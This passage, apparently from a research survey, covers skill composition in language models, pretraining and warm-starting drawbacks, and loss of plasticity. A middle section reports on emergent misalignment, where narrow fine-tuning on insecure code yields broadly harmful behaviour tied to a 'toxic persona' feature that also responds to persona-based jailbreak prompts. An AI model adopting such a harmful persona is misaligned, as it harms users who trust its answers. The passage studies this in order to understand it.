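| Single string functions | Single functions | No composition |
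| Single string functions | Simple combinations | New and longer combinations |
| Separate algebra problems | Chains of three to five | No improvement |
| Separate problems and two-part chains | Chains of three to five | Large improvement |

Yuan and colleagues report that ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of their results. But supervised training can teach composition in other settings. According to *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuning on texts that combined at most two skills helped models combine three or four, and training on one set of skills also helped with others. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), supervised training on composed problems worked better for familiar kinds of problem, but teaching the basic skills first and then using reinforcement learning worked better for unfamiliar ones.

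These experiments contradict the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights complete strategies. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though it also cites work by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Weak planning still limited their performance on unfamiliar problems.

The new abilities depend on old skills, as composition predicts, but the evidence concerns behaviour rather than circuits. A model that reasons in writing can apply *g*, write down the result and then apply *f* to it. Because the text connects the two skills, the only new circuit the model may need is one that selects the next step. Writing also avoids a problem that earlier networks had with chaining facts, in which a result appeared at too late a layer for another circuit to use. Once the model has written the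 result down, it is available from the first layer.

### A character from the pretraining text

Existing parts can also influence what a model learns in ways nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to features that represent characters.

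The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features and added them one at a time to the original model's activations. The feature that pushed the model most strongly towards misaligned behaviour responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a different character to play. OpenAI calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

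On this account, fine-tuning can fit many different bad examples by making one harmful character more active, which takes a smaller change than learning each bad answer separately. The character then also appears in conversations unrelated to the training data. This is amplification because the original model already behaves harmfully when someone activates the feature. Ward and colleagues' direction had no comparable effect until fine-tuning enabled the model to use it.

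A feature can cause misalignment without being the one that fine-tuning uses. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders also matched normal ones on a test of changing a model's output, so successful steering doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found one of the model's basic parts. A stronger test would block the toxic persona feature during fine-tuning and compare the result with runs that block other features of similar strength. If the model became just as misaligned in every run, fine-tuning wouldn't need the toxic persona feature.

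### When earlier training is a handicap

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that pretraining on ImageNet did little for accuracy on medical images, even though it gives a network detectors for edges and curves. Small, simple networks trained without it could do about as well as the large standard ones.

Where pretraining did help, feature reuse was only part of the reason. Some of the benefit came from the scale of the pretrained weights. That part would not require any useful features, just as the speed-up from Saxe and colleagues' orthogonal matrices did not.

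Earlier training can also make the final result worse. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied the common case where new data arrive after a network has already been trained. Networks that continued from their existing weights often did worse on unseen examples than networks trained from fresh random weights, even though both fitted the training data about equally well. Some training settings closed the gap, but they also lost most of the time that continuing from existing weights was meant to save.

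A network trained on a long series of tasks can lose much of its ability to learn, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated severe losses in networks that learned thousands of ImageNet-based tasks in sequence. This is a much harsher test than fine-tuning a language model once at a low learning rate, but it shows that learning another task doesn't always make a network a better starting point for the next one.

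Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two standard game-playing algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, gradually became unable to learn when the games kept changing. Their networks used ReLU neurons, which get no gradient while their output is zero, so a neuron that outputs zero on every input can't learn.

Replacing these neurons with a type that passes on negative totals through a second output reduced the loss of plasticity, but it did not make the agents good at reusing what they had learned in earlier games.
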